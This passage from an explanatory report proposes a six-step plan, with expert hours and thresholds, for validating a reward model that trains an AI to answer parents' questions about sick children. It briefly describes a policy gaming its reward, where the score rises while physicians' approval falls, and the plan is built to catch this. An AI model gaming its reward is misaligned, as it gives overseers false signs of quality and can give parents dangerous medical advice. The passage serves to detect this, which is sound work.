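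In 2021, medical-device regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for machine learning. Under these principles, developers should keep test data separate from training data, base reference labels on the best available methods and test the device under clinically relevant conditions. The principles concern the finished device, so they apply to a reward model only indirectly, as part of how the developer built the product. In 2024, the American Bar Association issued an opinion on generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, check the output as thoroughly as the task requires and supervise others who use the tools. The opinion sets duties for lawyers but no test for the AI model or the reward used to train it.

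A developer could therefore satisfy both documents without testing the reward model separately. Skipping that test would be a mistake, because a test of the finished product may reveal bad answers without showing which criterion or judge to fix.

### A validation plan for one medical reward

Suppose a developer wants to train a policy to answer parents' questions about sick children, using physicians' rubrics and an LLM judge. The plan below starts with 80 questions. Following Hisada and colleagues' budget, it allows 30 minutes per conversation for checking criteria and 15 minutes for judging answers. It allows two minutes for each comparison or planted error, about as long as lawyers needed to compare two answers in *JudgmentBench*.

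| Step | Expert time | Repair the reward if | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A physician checks the criteria against current local guidelines | 40 hours | A criterion contradicts a guideline without good reason | Hisada and colleagues; *Position* |
| 2. Two new physicians judge the answers and settle their differences, and another judges them separately | 60 hours | The judge matches the settled verdicts less often than the separate physician does | Hisada and colleagues; *RubricsTree* |
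| 3. Five physicians each compare 200 pairs of answers | 33 hours | Predicted preferences differ clearly from the votes | *RewardBench 2*, on general questions |
| 4. Two clinicians check 100 planted errors | 7 hours | A dangerous answer ties with the original or beats it | Farrow and colleagues |
| 5. During a short training run, physicians compare 50 new answers with old ones at each of four points | 7 hours | The reward rises while physicians' preference falls | Mahmoud and colleagues, with language models as graders |
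| 6. Physicians compare 300 pairs of final answers blind | 10 hours | They don't prefer the new policy, or they find dangerous answers | *ResidencyRL* |

The total is 157 hours, or $15,700 at $100 an hour, which is about what Lyu and colleagues spent building their rubrics. The thresholds are only a starting point, and a developer should choose the final values before seeing the results.

Step 3 needs preparation because a rubric gives points, not probabilities. The developer can use half of the pairs to fit a curve that converts a difference in points into a predicted share of votes, then test the predictions on the other half. If the curve predicts that 75% of physicians will prefer an answer with a 0.2-point lead but only 55% do, a small lead is weaker evidence of physicians' preference than predicted.

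In the fever example, step 4 would show that the rubric lacks a criterion on doses. The developer could add one requiring any paracetamol dose to suit the child's age and weight, then repeat the test with errors the criterion's writer had not seen. Otherwise the revised rubric may catch only the overdose that prompted the change. The developer should also repeat step 2 with answers collected in step 5, because training can make rare mistakes common.

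None of the studies in the table took a single reward model through all six steps. None ran the calibration test in step 3 in medicine, and Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to grade their policies through training. Alibaba's QuarkMed team had people label new answers during reinforcement learning, but did not report how closely the reward matched those labels as training progressed. That comparison would show most directly how long physicians' approval of a reward model remains valid once a policy starts training against it.
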